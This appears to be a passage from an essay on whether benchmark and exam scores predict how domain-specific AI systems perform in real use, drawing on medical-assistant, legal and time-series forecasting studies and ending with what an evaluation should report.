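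A randomised study gives stronger evidence that a good exam score isn't enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home.

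When Bean and colleagues gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. Using the models made no significant difference to how often people chose the right course of action.

Information got lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. Many people also left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

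Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a situation while its users scored below 20 per cent. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. But the study included only three models, so the comparison is mostly between medical situations and doesn't show whether better models would help people more.

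The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But inferring performance in public use from exam results would still be a problem, because the exam tests a model that is given a complete description, while in public use the result also depends on a worried person. Testing with simulated patients didn't solve this, since they did better than real people and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people.

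### Legal exams and legal work

In law, exam scores predict performance on real cases fairly well. *LegalScope* (2026) tested 28 groups of models on public exams and on real cases. The correlation between exam scores and scores on Chinese cases was 0.817. Predicting the case scores from exam scores would give errors about 42 per cent smaller than guessing the average every time. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.708, and some of the best models in the exams ranked lower on the cases.

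Scores on the Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.788 with performance on Chinese cases, which was no higher than the correlation for the full set of exams. The legal system may still matter, because the Chinese exams are only part of that set, and fewer questions usually give noisier scores.

*LexRubric* (2026) tested models on Chinese legal tasks and found that the best general-purpose models did better than most models built for law. The SaulLM models were among the legal models that did poorly, but their developers had built them mainly for other legal systems and languages. LegalOne-8B, the best of the legal models, scored 65.14 per cent and beat several general-purpose models. These results suggest that "law" is too broad a description of the models' domains, since SaulLM's results on English-language contracts would be a poor guide to its performance on Chinese legal tasks.

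Most strong models in the same study also did better on exam questions than on requests for legal advice, which were longer and more varied. This matters because, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) explains, most legal benchmarks supply the relevant facts and a clear question, and preparing these is part of a lawyer's work. The scores may therefore be a reasonable guide for a lawyer who will do that work for a client. Nobody has established how they relate to the results of people who represent themselves in court and have to work out on their own which facts matter.

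### What an evaluation should state

An evaluation of a domain-specific system is most useful if it specifies the intended domain, what the system relies on, the baselines, which domains its developers kept out of training, and what adapting it requires. Time-LLM, a language-model-based forecaster that Tan and colleagues tested, shows why each of these details matters.

A description of the intended domain should include how often each kind of problem occurs. Time-series forecasting, for example, includes predicting hourly electricity use, weekly flu cases and daily exchange rates. An average over Tan and colleagues' 13 data sets gives each data set the same weight, but few users have that mixture of problems. A power company should give most of the weight to electricity data, so it might choose a different forecaster than a hospital would.

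Evaluators should also state what structure the system exploits, and test that claim by removing the part that is supposed to exploit it. Time-LLM is supposed to benefit from what its language model learned from text. In his review of specialised architectures, Rezaee classifies it as a system that doesn't do its essential computation in language, and says that removing the language should therefore do little harm. Tan and colleagues' results fit this prediction because removing the language model lowered the error more often than it raised it. But those results came out two years before Rezaee's review, so they are not an independent test of his classification.

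A test needs both a simple baseline and a specialist system for comparison. A simple baseline, such as repeating last week's values, shows whether the problem is easy. A specialist system shows whether the user has a better option, but only if its developers have tuned it as carefully as the new system. Suppose someone tries 50 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and reports the best score on 1,600 test questions. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, that score will be about 82.2 per cent on average. A specialist system with the same true accuracy but only one attempt will seem about two points worse.

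To support a claim about new domains, developers have to keep whole domains out of training and tuning, not just some examples from each. Four of the 13 data sets come from electricity transformers. If a forecaster trains on three of them and does well on the fourth, that is little evidence that it would do well on flu or exchange rates. Counting those four as one domain leaves at most ten domains. Even if Time-LLM had beaten its simplified versions in all ten, and the ten were a random sample, the results would support only the claim that it wins in more than 74 per cent of new domains. Qiu and colleagues did test forecasters on data sets they had not trained on, but Time-LLM was not one of them, so those results don't show how it would do in new domains.

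Adapting a system to each new domain requires labelled examples, computing and expert time. Based on the training times that Tan and colleagues measured on weather records, adapting Time-LLM to 20 new series would take about 42 days, compared with about 40 minutes for a simplified version. Adaptation may also change how the models rank, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so it matters whether the reported scores come from before or after adaptation.
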